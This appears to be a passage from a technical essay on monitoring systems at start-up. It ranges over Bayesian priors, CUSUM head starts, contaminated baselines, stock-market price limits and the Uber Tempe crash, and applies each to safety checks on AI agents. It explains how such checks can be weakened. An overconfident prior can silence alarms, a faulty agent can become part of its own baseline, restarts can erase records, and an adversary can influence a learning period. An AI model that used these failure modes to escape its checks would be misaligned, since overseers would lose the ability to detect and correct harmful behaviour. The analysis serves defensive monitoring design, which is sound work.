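That result is plausible for light priors, as the response-time example shows. Suppose the service is sound and its normal mean is 220, but the prior mean is 200. With a weight of four readings, the Predictive Control Chart has a 3% chance of a false alarm on the first reading instead of 1%. After 20 readings the chance is back to about 1%. With a weight of 100, it starts at 5.6% and is still 4% after 20 readings. The data soon outweigh a light prior that is wrong, but a heavy one can cause trouble for hundreds of readings. A prior that is wrong in the other direction, toward the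 faulty level, causes missed faults, which are worse because the operator at least notices false alarms.

Priors are most useful when each sample is tiny. *A semi-empirical Bayesian chart to monitor Weibull percentiles* (2013) presents a chart for extremely small samples from the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for lifetimes and breaking strengths. Earlier charts of its type had been studied only with four or more items per sample. A factory that has to break parts to test them may be unable to afford samples that large.

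### How a confident prior can silence a check

A prior can also include the probability that the new system is faulty. The agent in the earlier example has a harm rate of 1% if it is sound and 10% if it is faulty. The check starts with the prior odds of a fault, updates them after each action, and raises an alarm when they reach 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. As in the betting test, a harmful action multiplies the odds by 10 and a harmless one by 0.909.

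If the operator believes that 10% of new models are faulty, the odds that a new model is faulty start at 1 to 9, or 0.11. One harmful action raises them to 1.11, and one harmless action then lowers them to 1.01, so one harmful action among the first two is enough for an alarm. If the first harmful action comes later, an alarm requires two harmful actions and at most 25 harmless ones in total.

With a prior of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two harmful actions raise them to 1.01, but even one harmless action would keep them below 1, so two are enough only if they are the agent's first two actions. Otherwise the check needs three harmful actions, with at most 24 harmless ones. If the operator estimates that one in 10,000 models is faulty, the check needs five harmful actions, again with at most 24 harmless ones, unless the agent's first four actions are all harmful.

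| Assumed share of faulty models | Faulty models caught in the first 30 actions | Sound models with a false alarm in the first 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 52% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.001% |

In the last case, the check runs from the first action but misses five of every six faulty models during the usual bypass period. A prior of zero would amount to a permanent bypass, because no number of harmful actions can raise odds of zero.

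This check is the betting test with a different threshold. With a prior of 1%, the odds reach 1 when the gambler's wealth reaches 99, and with a prior of 10%, when it reaches 9. The earlier threshold of 20 corresponds to a prior of about 4.8%. By Ville's inequality, a sound model has at most about a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm with the 1% prior, and 11% with the 10% prior. These limits hold even if the operator is wrong about how common faults are.

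Suppose the operator assumes that 1% of new models are faulty. If that is correct, at least half of all alarms will be true, because the check raises an alarm only when the probability of a fault is at least 50%. With the ten-action rule from the case for the bypass, only about 6% were true. But if 10% of models are actually faulty, then in 1,000 start-ups about 48 faulty models get through their first 30 actions without an alarm, compared with about 22 under the correct prior.

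Bourazas (2021), in *Self-Starting Methods in Bayesian Statistical Process Control & Monitoring*, develops a check that tracks the probability that a change has already occurred. The operator can set the limit on this probability from a tolerated false-alarm probability, for example 20% over 55 readings, instead of using 50%.

### Using stored data only if they match

Instead of choosing the weight of old data in advance, an operator can let the live data decide whether to use them. Sun and colleagues, whose check abstains when a score is too close to an uncertain threshold, add a rule for this. Suppose a company has stored several sets of scores, perhaps one for each type of sensor, and anomalies are scores above the 99th percentile:

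1. From each stored set, compute an interval that very probably contains its 99th percentile.
2. Compute the same kind of interval from the live scores.
3. If exactly one stored interval overlaps the live one, combine that set with the live scores and compute a narrower interval from both.
4. If none or more than one overlaps, use only the live scores.

Sun and colleagues show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a stored set of *N* scores with the right percentile reduces the number of abstentions over *T* live scores from √*T* to √(*N* + *T*) − √*N*. With 10,000 stored scores and 2,000 live ones, the number would fall from about 45 to 9.5.

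When none of the stored sets is relevant, the check may use a wrong one for a time. The live interval narrows as scores arrive, and eventually it no longer overlaps the wrong set's interval. The extra mistakes and abstentions cannot exceed the number of scores needed to separate the two intervals, regardless of the length of the stream or the size of the archive. The proof assumes that the stored sets are large enough to tell apart.

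In the tests on artificial streams described earlier, stored data reduced abstentions from 12.1% to 9.3% when the distribution stayed the same. When the distribution changed several times, abstentions fell from 32.7% to 18.9%, and mistakes fell from 5.2 to 2.0 per stream. Sun and colleagues also used streams of 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, with even digits as normal and odd ones as anomalies. A neural network produced the scores. Stored data reduced the average number of abstentions from 133 to 89 and mistakes from 3.9 to 2.1.

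The rule is awkward for a cold start, however, because the first live interval is so wide that it overlaps everything. If there are several stored sets, the check can't choose between them and uses none, even though this is when it has the least data. If there is only one, the check uses it immediately, whether or not it is relevant.

Stored data whose 99th percentile is too high are the most dangerous, because they lead the check to clear scores it should flag. They are also the hardest to reject, because doing so requires an upper limit on the live 99th percentile. At 95% confidence, that takes at least 299 live scores, even if the stored data are tested only once. Stored data whose 99th percentile is too low can be rejected sooner, because a few high live scores are enough.

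A system that is faulty from the start causes another problem. If the new agent does harm ten times as often as the old one, its highest scores soon rule out the old version's data. The check then discards the old data as irrelevant and learns its threshold from the faulty agent, although those data were the only evidence that something was wrong. The rule compares just one percentile, so it can also accept an archive that differs everywhere else. Operators who use it should log every rejected archive and find out why it didn't match.

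### When the new version differs from the old

Critics of borrowed data point out that companies release new versions to change something. The old record is least informative about the changed part, which is where a new fault is most likely to be. Suppose the old agent deleted files only when a user asked, and its log contains 1,000 deletions, almost none of which caused harm. The new version deletes files that it judges are no longer needed. A check that relies on the old log would treat these deletions as very likely safe, even though the log covers only deletions that users requested.

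The robot monitors of Jadhav and colleagues did little better than chance after a change of task and model, which supports this concern. Thai and Nguyen found with their product pictures that the size of an archive can also be a very misleading guide to how much weight it deserves.

Supporters reply that the operator can discount old data where the system has changed. For example, a power prior could give full weight to data on the old agent's messages, which work as before, and almost none to data on its deletions. This is sensible, but the operator has to know what changed, and retraining a language model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch.

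A conflict check needs less foresight. Before combining the old and new data, it calculates how probable the new data would be if the prior were right. Under the heavy prior from above, with ten harmful actions in 1,000, the chance of three or more harmful actions among the first 30 is only about 0.4%. This low probability signals a conflict that the combined estimate of 1.3% doesn't reveal. The small sample still limits the check, because a model with a 10% harm rate produces three or more harmful actions in 30 only 59% of the time.

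The operator can also build the doubt into the prior, for example by putting a 90% probability on the new version resembling the old one and 10% on a separate prior that treats every harm rate as equally likely. If three of the first 30 actions are harmful, the 10% rises to 49%, and the estimated harm rate is about 6.7% instead of 1.3%. If all 30 are harmless, the 10% falls to about 0.5%, and the old record keeps nearly all its influence. This seems the best of the replies because it gives a useful starting estimate when the versions are alike and quickly reduces the old record's influence when they are not, though someone still has to choose the 10%.

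Past releases are the natural source for that number and for the share of faulty models, but most companies have few of them. By the same calculation as for clean actions, 20 releases without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of up to 14%. Supporting a prior of 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 fault-free releases, and they would have to resemble the next one.

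## Whether faults are more common at start-up

The number of harmful actions that go unchecked during a bypass depends on the share of faults that are present at start-up or begin soon after it. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions between restarts and the operator skips the check for the first 30. A faulty agent does harm in 10% of its actions, as before. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any action, one in 100 begins during the bypass, and about one harmful action goes unchecked for every 65 faults. If half of all faults are present from the first action, about 1.5 harmful actions go unchecked per fault on average, roughly 100 times as many.

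Faults can cluster at start-up and still be rare there, so supporters and critics of skipping the check can both be right. Suppose one new version in 100 is faulty from its first action, and another one in 100 becomes faulty at some point in the next 3,000 actions. Half of all faults are then present at start-up, and skipping the check would miss them during that period. But 99 new versions in 100 have no fault at start-up, so most of the alarms a sensitive check raises in that period will be false.

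### Giving the check a head start

*Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes* (Lucas and Crosier, 2000; first published in 1982) describes an industrial control chart that does the opposite of a bypass, because it is most sensitive in its first readings. It is a CUSUM like the self-starting one, but with a known target. The chart sums each reading's distance from the target in standard deviations, minus the allowance *k*, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit *h*. The sum in an ordinary CUSUM starts at 0, but here it has a head start that puts it part of the way to the limit, commonly at *h*/2. A second sum, with its own head start, tracks downward shifts.

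*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses a simulated series from the earlier article, part of which has a mean about one standard deviation too high. The table shows the upward sum for six readings from that part, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Reading | Value | Sum starting at 0 | Sum starting at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
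| 3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 (alarm) |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.6 | |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5.1 (alarm) | |

In a sound process, the head start usually disappears quickly, because the sum loses 0.5 per reading on average. In the same series, the readings from before the shift begin with 1.0, −0.5, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Starting at 2.5, the sum goes to 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0. From then on it is the same as the ordinary sum.

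Lucas and Saccucci give the average run lengths for both versions of this chart, with any shift present from the first reading.

| Shift in standard deviations | Ordinary CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 6.35 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 1.54 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the head start cuts the delay by 39%. If the engineer instead skipped the first 30 readings and then started the ordinary chart, the alarm would come at about the 40th reading.

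If the process starts out sound, the head start only reduces the average over a long run from 465 readings to 430. Lucas and Crosier conclude that it has little effect in this case, and JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026), part of the documentation for a statistics program, repeats this. But once both sums have dropped to 0, the chart behaves as if it had never had a head start, so nearly all of the loss must come from false alarms soon after start-up. A drop of this size implies such alarms in roughly 8% of sound start-ups, or about four a year for a machine that restarts every week.

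Whether the head start is worth using depends on how many start-ups are faulty. If one start-up in 100 has a shift of one standard deviation, the head start causes about eight extra false alarms per 100 start-ups and detects the shift about four readings sooner. If half have such a shift, it causes about four extra false alarms and detects the 50 shifts a total of about 200 readings sooner.

A head start also needs a known target, so it does not solve the self-starting CUSUM's problem with faults that are present from the first reading.

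### Why faults might cluster at start-up

Lucas and Saccucci give two reasons why a process is more likely to be off target when a chart starts. The process may have start-up problems, or the chart may be restarting after an alarm and a repair that didn't work. Their article shows the effect of a head start, but it gives no figures for how often either problem occurs, so we can't tell from it how often a process needs one.

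The argument about repairs is the more convincing of the two, because a restart after an alarm follows a known fault. Suppose the agent was deleting the wrong files and an engineer changed its instructions. If one such repair in four fails, the odds of a fault are 1 to 3. A harmful first action multiplies those odds by ten, so the probability that the repair failed rises to 77%. For a new version with prior odds of 1 to 99, the same action raises the probability of a fault to 9%. A bypass that restarts its count after every alarm therefore turns off the check when a fault is unusually likely.

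The case for new software is similar but weaker. An update can introduce a fault that is present from the first action, and if nobody changes the program afterwards, no more faults are introduced that way. Other faults take time to develop. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for days, and an agent may do well until its users start asking for something new. In machines, a badly fitted part can fail at once, while a bearing takes years to wear out. The proportion of faults that appear early will differ between systems, and so will the harm they do. In the earlier example of language-model training runs, the low initial learning rate limited the damage from a bad gradient.

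### Head starts when nobody knows when a fault will begin

A head start may also be justified even if faults aren't more common early on, because some charts are insensitive at first. One example is the chart that Lucas and Saccucci mainly study in their article, which keeps a running average that gives each new reading a fixed weight. Suppose the weight is 10% and a sound process sets off a false alarm every 500 readings on average. The running average starts at the target, and a single reading moves it only a tenth of the way toward that reading's value, so the first reading has to be about 6.5 standard deviations from the target to trigger an alarm.

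The engineer can correct this with two running averages, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. A first reading of about 3.6 standard deviations is then enough to raise an alarm. For a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay falls from 10.3 readings to 6.9, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 500 readings to 468. Starting three quarters of the way to the limits reduces the delay to 4.6 readings, but the time to a false alarm drops to 382. Lucas and Saccucci found that starting about halfway worked well in the situations they examined.

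Polunchenko (2016), in *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart*, studied head starts for another chart, which updates a number *R* after each reading:

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *L*ₙ, starting from *R*₀ = *r*

*L*ₙ is the likelihood ratio that the betting test uses, and the chart raises an alarm when *R* reaches a limit *A*. In betting terms, the chart stakes 1 before each reading on a fault that begins at that reading. A head start of *r* adds *r* to the stake on a fault present from the first reading.

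Without a head start, this chart has its longest average delay when the fault is present from the beginning. A head start shortens that delay, but the engineer then has to raise *A* to keep the same average time between false alarms, which makes the chart slower to detect later faults. Polunchenko looked for the head start that minimizes the worst average delay over all possible fault start times. For a shift of half a standard deviation and a false alarm every 500 readings on average, the best *r* is about 14.4, which gives a worst average delay of 22.5 readings. No chart with the same average time between false alarms can do noticeably better.

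This is a good reason to use a modest head start when nobody knows when a fault will begin. Polunchenko's head start is milder than Lucas and Crosier's. For a shift of one standard deviation and the same false-alarm target, Polunchenko's best head start gives a fault from the first reading about 5 times the weight of one that begins later, compared with about 12 times for a CUSUM starting at 2.5. On the six readings in the table above, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart raises its alarm at the sixth with or without Polunchenko's head start. If a process will probably stay free of faults for a long time, Polunchenko sees no need for a head start, because it would only delay the detection of later faults.

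### Price limits when the stock market opens

One check in the US stock market has a cold start every morning. After a sudden crash in May 2010, the exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), rules that keep trades in a share close to a reference price, normally the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the current rules. Most large companies' shares may trade within 5% of the reference price. If buyers' bids reach the upper limit or sellers' offers reach the lower one, and the quote stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

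When the market opens at 9:30, there are no regular trades from the previous five minutes. In 2015, the first reference price was the price of the opening trade on the share's main exchange. If the exchange opened with quotes but no trade, the rules used the midpoint between the bid and the offer (Federal Register, 2016). The rules also doubled the permitted distance from the reference price until 9:45, which made the check less sensitive at the start, whereas a head start makes a check more sensitive.

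A midpoint can be a poor baseline. Suppose a fund closed at $50 and opens the next day with a bid of $30 and an offer of $51. The midpoint is $40.50, so a doubled limit of 10% allows trades between $36.45 and $44.55. If the fund is still worth $48, buyers will bid up to the limit and trigger a pause, although the price is only returning to normal.

On Monday, 24 August 2015, the market fell sharply around the opening. *Equity market volatility*, a research note by the market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that between 9:30 and 9:45 more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell to a daily low at least 10% below Friday's close. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three halts each.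 Four in five exchange-traded products had no halts.

These totals don't show how many halts resulted from poor reference prices and how many from the fall itself. The exchanges' broader analysis, which the SEC cites, suggests that poor reference prices were often the cause. The exchanges found that the midpoint was often skewed and that most halts were in securities without an opening trade.

Another check had the opposite problem that morning. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have stopped trading across the market for 15 minutes, but the index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened on their main exchange. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC's summary, reports that the index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The old prices probably explain much of the gap. The halt never triggered, and it is hard to say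 whether it would have helped, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

The exchanges later changed several rules. From July 2016, if a share opened without a trade, its first reference price was the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint. *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* (Hughes) found that trading pauses then fell by more than 75%, and by more in the first 30 minutes of the day. This is strong evidence that many of the earlier pauses were unnecessary, though a fall in pauses alone can't show that the check still catches real disturbances.

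Every pause also creates another cold start when trading resumes. Since November 2017, trading in a paused share can't resume until its main exchange holds an auction to find a new price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes this change and approves another, which ended the doubled limits in the first 15 minutes of trading. The sudden tightening of those limits at 9:45 had been causing alarms. According to the exchanges, more than 21% of all pauses and limit states (the 15-second warnings before a pause) came in the next five minutes. A bypass that ends abruptly can produce a similar burst of alarms, so the timing of the alarms may not show when the faults began.

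Pauses are still more common at the opening. In 2025, the first 15 minutes made up about 4% of the trading day but had 1,823 of the 10,763 pauses, or 17%. Some of these pauses probably reflect real trouble, because prices are usually most volatile in those minutes and there are fewer orders to absorb a large trade. Early warnings were also about as persistent as later ones, with about 12% of early limit states leading to a pause, compared with 11% between 9:45 and the last 25 minutes of the day. The stock market therefore gives some support to both sides, since early alarms remained frequent after the exchanges improved the baseline, but a large share of the original ones had probably been false.

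Harmless start-up disturbances can cause false alarms in other checks too. After a restart, an online service may respond slowly until it has stored frequently used data in memory. If this raises response times by one standard deviation for eight readings, a CUSUM with a head start will often raise an alarm, because its average delay is 6.35 readings. The ordinary chart has an average delay of 10.4 readings, so it is less likely to raise an alarm during the slow period. An operator who knows about the slow period can give the check a different limit for those readings and still stop the service if response times go far beyond it.

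### Using a record of past faults

The best evidence for a particular system is a record of when its past faults began. The operator needs to know how many actions after start-up each fault began, and how many actions the system has taken in total in the early and later periods. Without those totals, a system that restarts often may seem more prone to faults at start-up only because so many of its actions come soon after a restart.

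A short record can be enough to show that faults cluster strongly at start-up. Suppose an agent has had 20 faults, and the first 30 actions after a restart make up 1% of all its actions. If faults were equally likely to begin at any action, the chance that two or more of the 20 would begin in that early period is 1.7%. Two early faults would therefore be good evidence that the risk is higher at start-up.

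Showing that early faults are rare takes much more data. If none of the 20 faults began in the first 30 actions, up to 14% of faults could still begin there, by the same calculation as for clean actions. That is 14 times the share expected if timing made no difference, so the absence of early faults in this sample is weak support for a bypass.

The record also has to show when faults began, not when the check found them. A system that bypasses the check for its first 30 actions can't raise an alarm during them, so a list of alarms will make start-up look safe. The operator should search the logs for the first harmful action. If the logs from the bypass period are missing, the record can't show whether faults are more common at start-up.

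Recording the kind of start-up also helps, because the risk of a fault may be very different after a routine restart, a new version or a repair. If nearly all early faults follow repairs, the operator can use a head start or human review after a repair and a less sensitive check after a routine restart. An operator with no usable record can choose a mild head start like Polunchenko's if the normal level is known, and begin recording from the first action.

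## What happens when the baseline is contaminated or erased

Even if faults are rare at start-up, one that begins there can do harm long after the warm-up period ends. The check protects users after the agent's first 30 unchecked actions, as supporters of skipping it at start-up assume, only if the data from those actions are sound and the sample count never returns to zero. If a fault is present while the check is collecting its baseline data, it becomes part of the baseline, and the check may fail to detect it for as long as that baseline lasts. If every restart or alarm deletes the baseline, the agent takes another 30 unchecked actions each time.

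### How a check learns a fault as normal

Bourazas illustrates this problem with 30 simulated readings that have a standard deviation of 1. The first ten have a mean of 0 and the other 20 have a mean of 1. A self-starting CUSUM with an allowance *k* of 0.25 and a limit of 4.5 detects the shift in this example, but shift absorption, described earlier, can weaken the signal.

A simplified version shows how fast this happens. Suppose the ten sound readings average exactly 0, every faulty reading is exactly 1, and the standard deviation is known. The first faulty reading is 1 above the running mean. Including it raises the mean to 1/11, so the second is only about 0.91 above. After *n* sound readings and *j* faulty ones, the next faulty reading is *n*/(*n* + *j*) above the mean. With ten of each, that distance is 0.5, half of what it was for the first faulty reading.

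The chart subtracts 0.25 from each of these distances and adds the result to its sum. The sum passes 4.5 at the tenth faulty reading and peaks at about 6.7 around the thirtieth. After that it falls, even though the fault is still there.

A limit of 4.5 is convenient for teaching, but it would give a false alarm roughly every 100 readings. To reduce that to one every 370 readings, as in Bourazas's comparison of charts, the limit has to be about 8 if the chart is used to detect shifts in both directions. The table shows when the simplified chart gives an alarm.

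| Sound readings before the shift | Alarm with a limit of 4.5 | Alarm with a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | Never |
| 10 | 10th faulty reading | Never |
| 20 | 8th | 17th |
| 50 | 7th | 13th |
| Normal level known in advance | 7th | 11th |

This helps explain why the delays in the comparison were so much longer after ten sound readings than after 50. After only ten, average faulty readings never bring the sum to the higher limit, so the alarm depends on a chance run of high readings.

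Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner (2021), in *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations*, simulated a self-starting chart for processes with 30 to 100 measurements per reading. After 20 to 1,000 fault-free readings, they introduced a fault so large that a chart based on the true normal state would nearly always detect it at once. Their chart could still take a long time to detect it after a short fault-free period, and needed 200 to 300 fault-free readings to reach its best performance. They show the delays only in a graph and call the improvement slight in one sentence and significant in the next, so it is unclear how much the extra readings help.

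A longer warm-up period doesn't help if the same share of the data still comes from the fault. In another simulation, Ebadi and colleagues assumed a baseline of 100,000 readings and took 10% or 20% of them from the faulty state that the chart would later have to detect. An older chart designed to resist contamination was still slow to detect even large faults, while the new chart was hardly affected.

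Both charts use robust estimates, which give little or no weight to readings far from the rest. The median is a simple example. If 20% of the baseline comes from a fault that raises readings by five standard deviations, the mean rises by one standard deviation and the median by only about 0.3. If the fault raises readings by only one standard deviation, the median is hardly better than the mean, rising by 0.18 compared with 0.20. Once most of the readings are faulty, the median is closer to the faulty level than to the normal one.

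Contamination also seems to occur in real baselines. Ebadi and colleagues applied their chart to 1,567 readings from a semiconductor factory, using the first 1,253 as the baseline. The chart suggested that the first 200 readings had a different mean from the rest. An engineer who had stopped collecting after 200 readings would have built the whole baseline from unusual data, and could not have known it from those readings alone.

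An adversary who can influence the system during a learning period can exploit it too.

### Leaving out suspect data

One precaution is to keep suspect readings out of the baseline. After the warm-up period, the chart of Ebadi and colleagues does this by updating its estimates only with readings it has classified as normal. But the baseline then depends on the check's earlier classifications, so one mistake can lead to others.

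If a check estimates the standard deviation only from the readings it accepts, the estimate is too small because the extremes are missing. With limits at two standard deviations from the mean, the check initially rejects about 4.6% of normal readings. The low estimate then moves the limits inward, which excludes more readings and makes the next estimate smaller still. The limits eventually settle at about 1.45 true standard deviations from the mean, and the check rejects about 15% of normal readings. With limits at three standard deviations, the effect is tiny, and the check rejects 0.31% instead of 0.27%.

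Excluding rejected values from the baseline causes more trouble when the normal level moves. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a check for software that orders machine repairs with the help of a language model. Another program estimates from sensor data how many operating cycles a machine has left. The check compares each estimate with the last few it accepted for that machine, assuming that remaining life never increases, and decreases by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. It sends a rejected estimate to a human planner and leaves it out of the history.

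Suppose the history implies that a machine has 60 cycles left, but the program now estimates 40. If the check allows a gap of at most 15, it rejects the estimate. One cycle later, the history implies 59 and the program estimates 39. The gap is still 20, so the check rejects that estimate too, and it can keep rejecting later ones even if the lower figure is correct.

Arunkumar and colleagues first set the thresholds from individual estimates, with a target of 5% false rejections. They then tested the check on 10,196 estimates for 100 simulated jet engines. The first two columns of figures give the share of all sound estimates that the check rejected, and the last two give the share for an engine at the 90th percentile for rejections.

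| Check | All engines, before recalibration | All engines, after | 90th percentile, before | 90th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, no history | 5.8% | 0.4% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Last 5 accepted estimates | 14.0% | 3.4% | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Last 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% | 19.4% | 9.2% |
| Last 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

With a history of five estimates, the check rejected 14% of sound estimates, nearly three times the intended rate, and some engines lost a third of theirs. The fixed range, which has no history to go out of date, rejected 5.8%, also slightly above the target. Exclusion therefore doesn't explain all of the excess, but it probably explains most of the difference between the two rates. The history of 30 estimates met the target without any correction, so a longer history may be the simplest remedy.

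Arunkumar and colleagues recalibrated by running the complete check on whole engine records, starting each with an empty history, and counting the rejections. They added one imaginary engine whose estimates are all rejected, then widened the thresholds until the average share of rejections was at most 5%. Using whole records accounts for runs of rejections, which a calibration on separate estimates misses. However, wider thresholds also let larger real errors through.

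Each engine now counts as one sample, however many estimates its record contains. A 5% target needs at least 19 engines and a 1% target at least 99, the same minimums as for a conformal threshold. Arunkumar and colleagues used 50 engines for each calibration, so at 1% the threshold became infinite and the check never rejected anything. The engines must also resemble those the check will be used on, which is hard to ensure for a new design.

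Every rejected estimate already goes to a planner, so operators can also limit these runs by having the software add an estimate to the history when the planner confirms that it is correct. The baseline would then follow real changes, but it would also depend on how careful the planner is.

### Judging without learning

A bypass turns off a check's verdicts at start-up but usually still lets the check learn from new data. Cisco's patent *Warm-start with knowledge and data based grace period for live anomaly detection* describes a network monitor that instead scores new observations after a restart, using a stored model of normal traffic. During a grace period, a filter keeps those observations from updating the model.

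The first observations after a restart can be misleading even on a healthy network. The monitor underestimates how long connections last, because it has only just begun to time them, and overestimates how many are new. A model that learned from these figures would get worse within minutes of loading.

The grace period can last for a fixed minimum time, chosen from what engineers know about the software, or until the scores have stayed close to normal for a while. The second rule has a weakness similar to ConfGuard's. If the network changed during the shutdown, the scores may stay high, and the model can't learn the new normal. If the stored model doesn't recognise a fault, the scores can stay low, and the filter then lets the faulty data in. Combining a fixed minimum with a human decision after a set maximum would avoid waiting forever, but it wouldn't reveal such a fault.

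Cisco also warns that if anomalies are always present where a monitor learns, its model will not represent normal behaviour. The patent therefore allows a monitor to load a model from a cleaner network, or one built from tens or hundreds of monitors so that a problem at one site has little influence. This protects well against a local fault, but much less when every site runs the same defective software.

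In the patent's example, restarted monitors settle quickly at low scores. This is evidence of fewer false alarms, but a contaminated model can also give low scores.

### Starting again after an alarm

Some detectors erase their own baseline. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) studies one that monitors a classifier for a rise in mistakes. After an alarm, the software resets the classifier, discards all earlier data and starts learning from the next observation. If the cause of the alarm is still present, or another fault begins at once, the software has no record of the earlier state for comparison.

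In their simulations, a change detector helped less when the change came after a short history. On two artificial data sets, the relation between the data and the correct answers reversed after either 50 or 200 observations. With a simple linear classifier and a detector with about one false alarm per 600 observations, average accuracy on the two data sets was 59% and 77% when the change came after 50 observations, and 71% and 90% when it came after 200. Without a detector, accuracy was between 50% and 52% in all four cases. Part of the gap between early and late changes arises because the streams with an early change were shorter and left the classifier only 50 observations to relearn.

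If the detector also has a minimum count, as DDM does, a reset restarts the unchecked period. Suppose a check raises a false alarm after 100 samples on average and then skips the next 30. It is off for 30 of every 130 samples, or 23% of the time, even if no fault ever occurs.

Ross and colleagues reduce the loss with a warning level set at half the margin for an alarm. The software stores the observations that arrive after a warning and retrains the classifier on them if an alarm follows. Fewer than ten stored observations were usually enough to help, though accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point. This method suits a classifier that has to adapt to new conditions, but it can be dangerous for a safety check, because the stored observations come from the time of the suspected fault and a baseline built from them would treat that fault as normal.

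In *CUSUM Average Run Length*, Lombard and Hawkins (2019) describe the two ways to restart a chart after an alarm. The engineer can gather fresh warm-up readings or return to the baseline set by the original ones. They argue that the self-starting CUSUM requires fresh readings because its stated false-alarm rate is an average over all possible warm-up samples.

For example, suppose half of all possible warm-up samples lead to a false alarm every 200 readings on average, and the other half to one every 540 readings. An engineer who gathers a new sample after each alarm will average 370 readings between false alarms in the long run. One who keeps the first sample will average either 200 or 540, without knowing which.

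Their argument is correct if the process is sound, as they assume, but an alarm puts that assumption in doubt. Fresh readings may contain the fault that raised the alarm, and a new baseline built from them would then hide it. Bourazas instead advises engineers to stop the process, investigate, and, if they correct something, restart the chart from the earlier sound data.

Keeping the old baseline is usually better for a safety check. An uncertain false-alarm rate is inconvenient, but the operator can measure it over time, whereas a fault in the new baseline may never be noticed. The exception is a legitimate change, such as a faster processor that shortens every response time. The operator can then gather new readings, but should keep the old baseline until someone confirms that the change is harmless.

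### The lost track in Tempe

Software can also lose an object's history without a restart. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system normally used an object's past positions to predict its path, but stopped using them when it reclassified the object.

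The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then changed its classification repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
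| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

After each change, the system treated her as newly detected and predicted that she would stay where she was. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. The data included the positions that showed her crossing the road, but the prediction no longer used them.

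The delay mattered because the car still had time to stop 2.6 seconds before the impact, but not 1.5 seconds before. The system could plan to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed at least 1.4 seconds to build up to that. At 45 miles per hour, stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact. Keeping the history might not have saved her, though, because the system could still have predicted the wrong path.

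Other safeguards also failed or were missing. A human operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and the NTSB notes that the car's own collision-avoidance system was designed to switch off during Uber's tests. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include the tracking history in its predictions.

The system was predicting paths, not checking against a baseline, but a baseline check can also treat a relabelled object as new. If a monitor files its records under a service's name or version number, renaming the service can erase the baseline even though nothing else has changed. The monitor should keep the record and let an engineer decide how much of it still applies.

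### Why exempting newcomers rewards a fresh start

Rules for handling missing histories also affect how people behave. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses online communities in which anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name. If everyone trusts newcomers, a person with a bad record gains more from taking a new name than from behaving well.

Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a good record. This removes the reward for starting over, but honest newcomers are treated worse too. In their model, no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation. An entry fee would let the community trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who have little to gain from joining.

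A bypass at start-up exempts newcomers from the safety check, while a restriction at start-up places a burden on them. Suppose a service reviews each new customer's first 30 requests by hand. That covers 1% of the requests from a customer who makes 3,000, but 75% from one who makes only 40. The burden is heaviest for people who use the service briefly, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

An operator's own staff can have this incentive too. If a restart disables a check for 30 actions, an engineer with a deadline may restart the agent instead of investigating an alarm. Friedman and Resnick also discuss free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, so that a record stays with its owner. An operator can do much the same by storing the agent's baseline and recent alarms where a restart doesn't delete them. This removes most of the reward for restarting without burdening newcomers, but it works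 only where the operator controls the identities.

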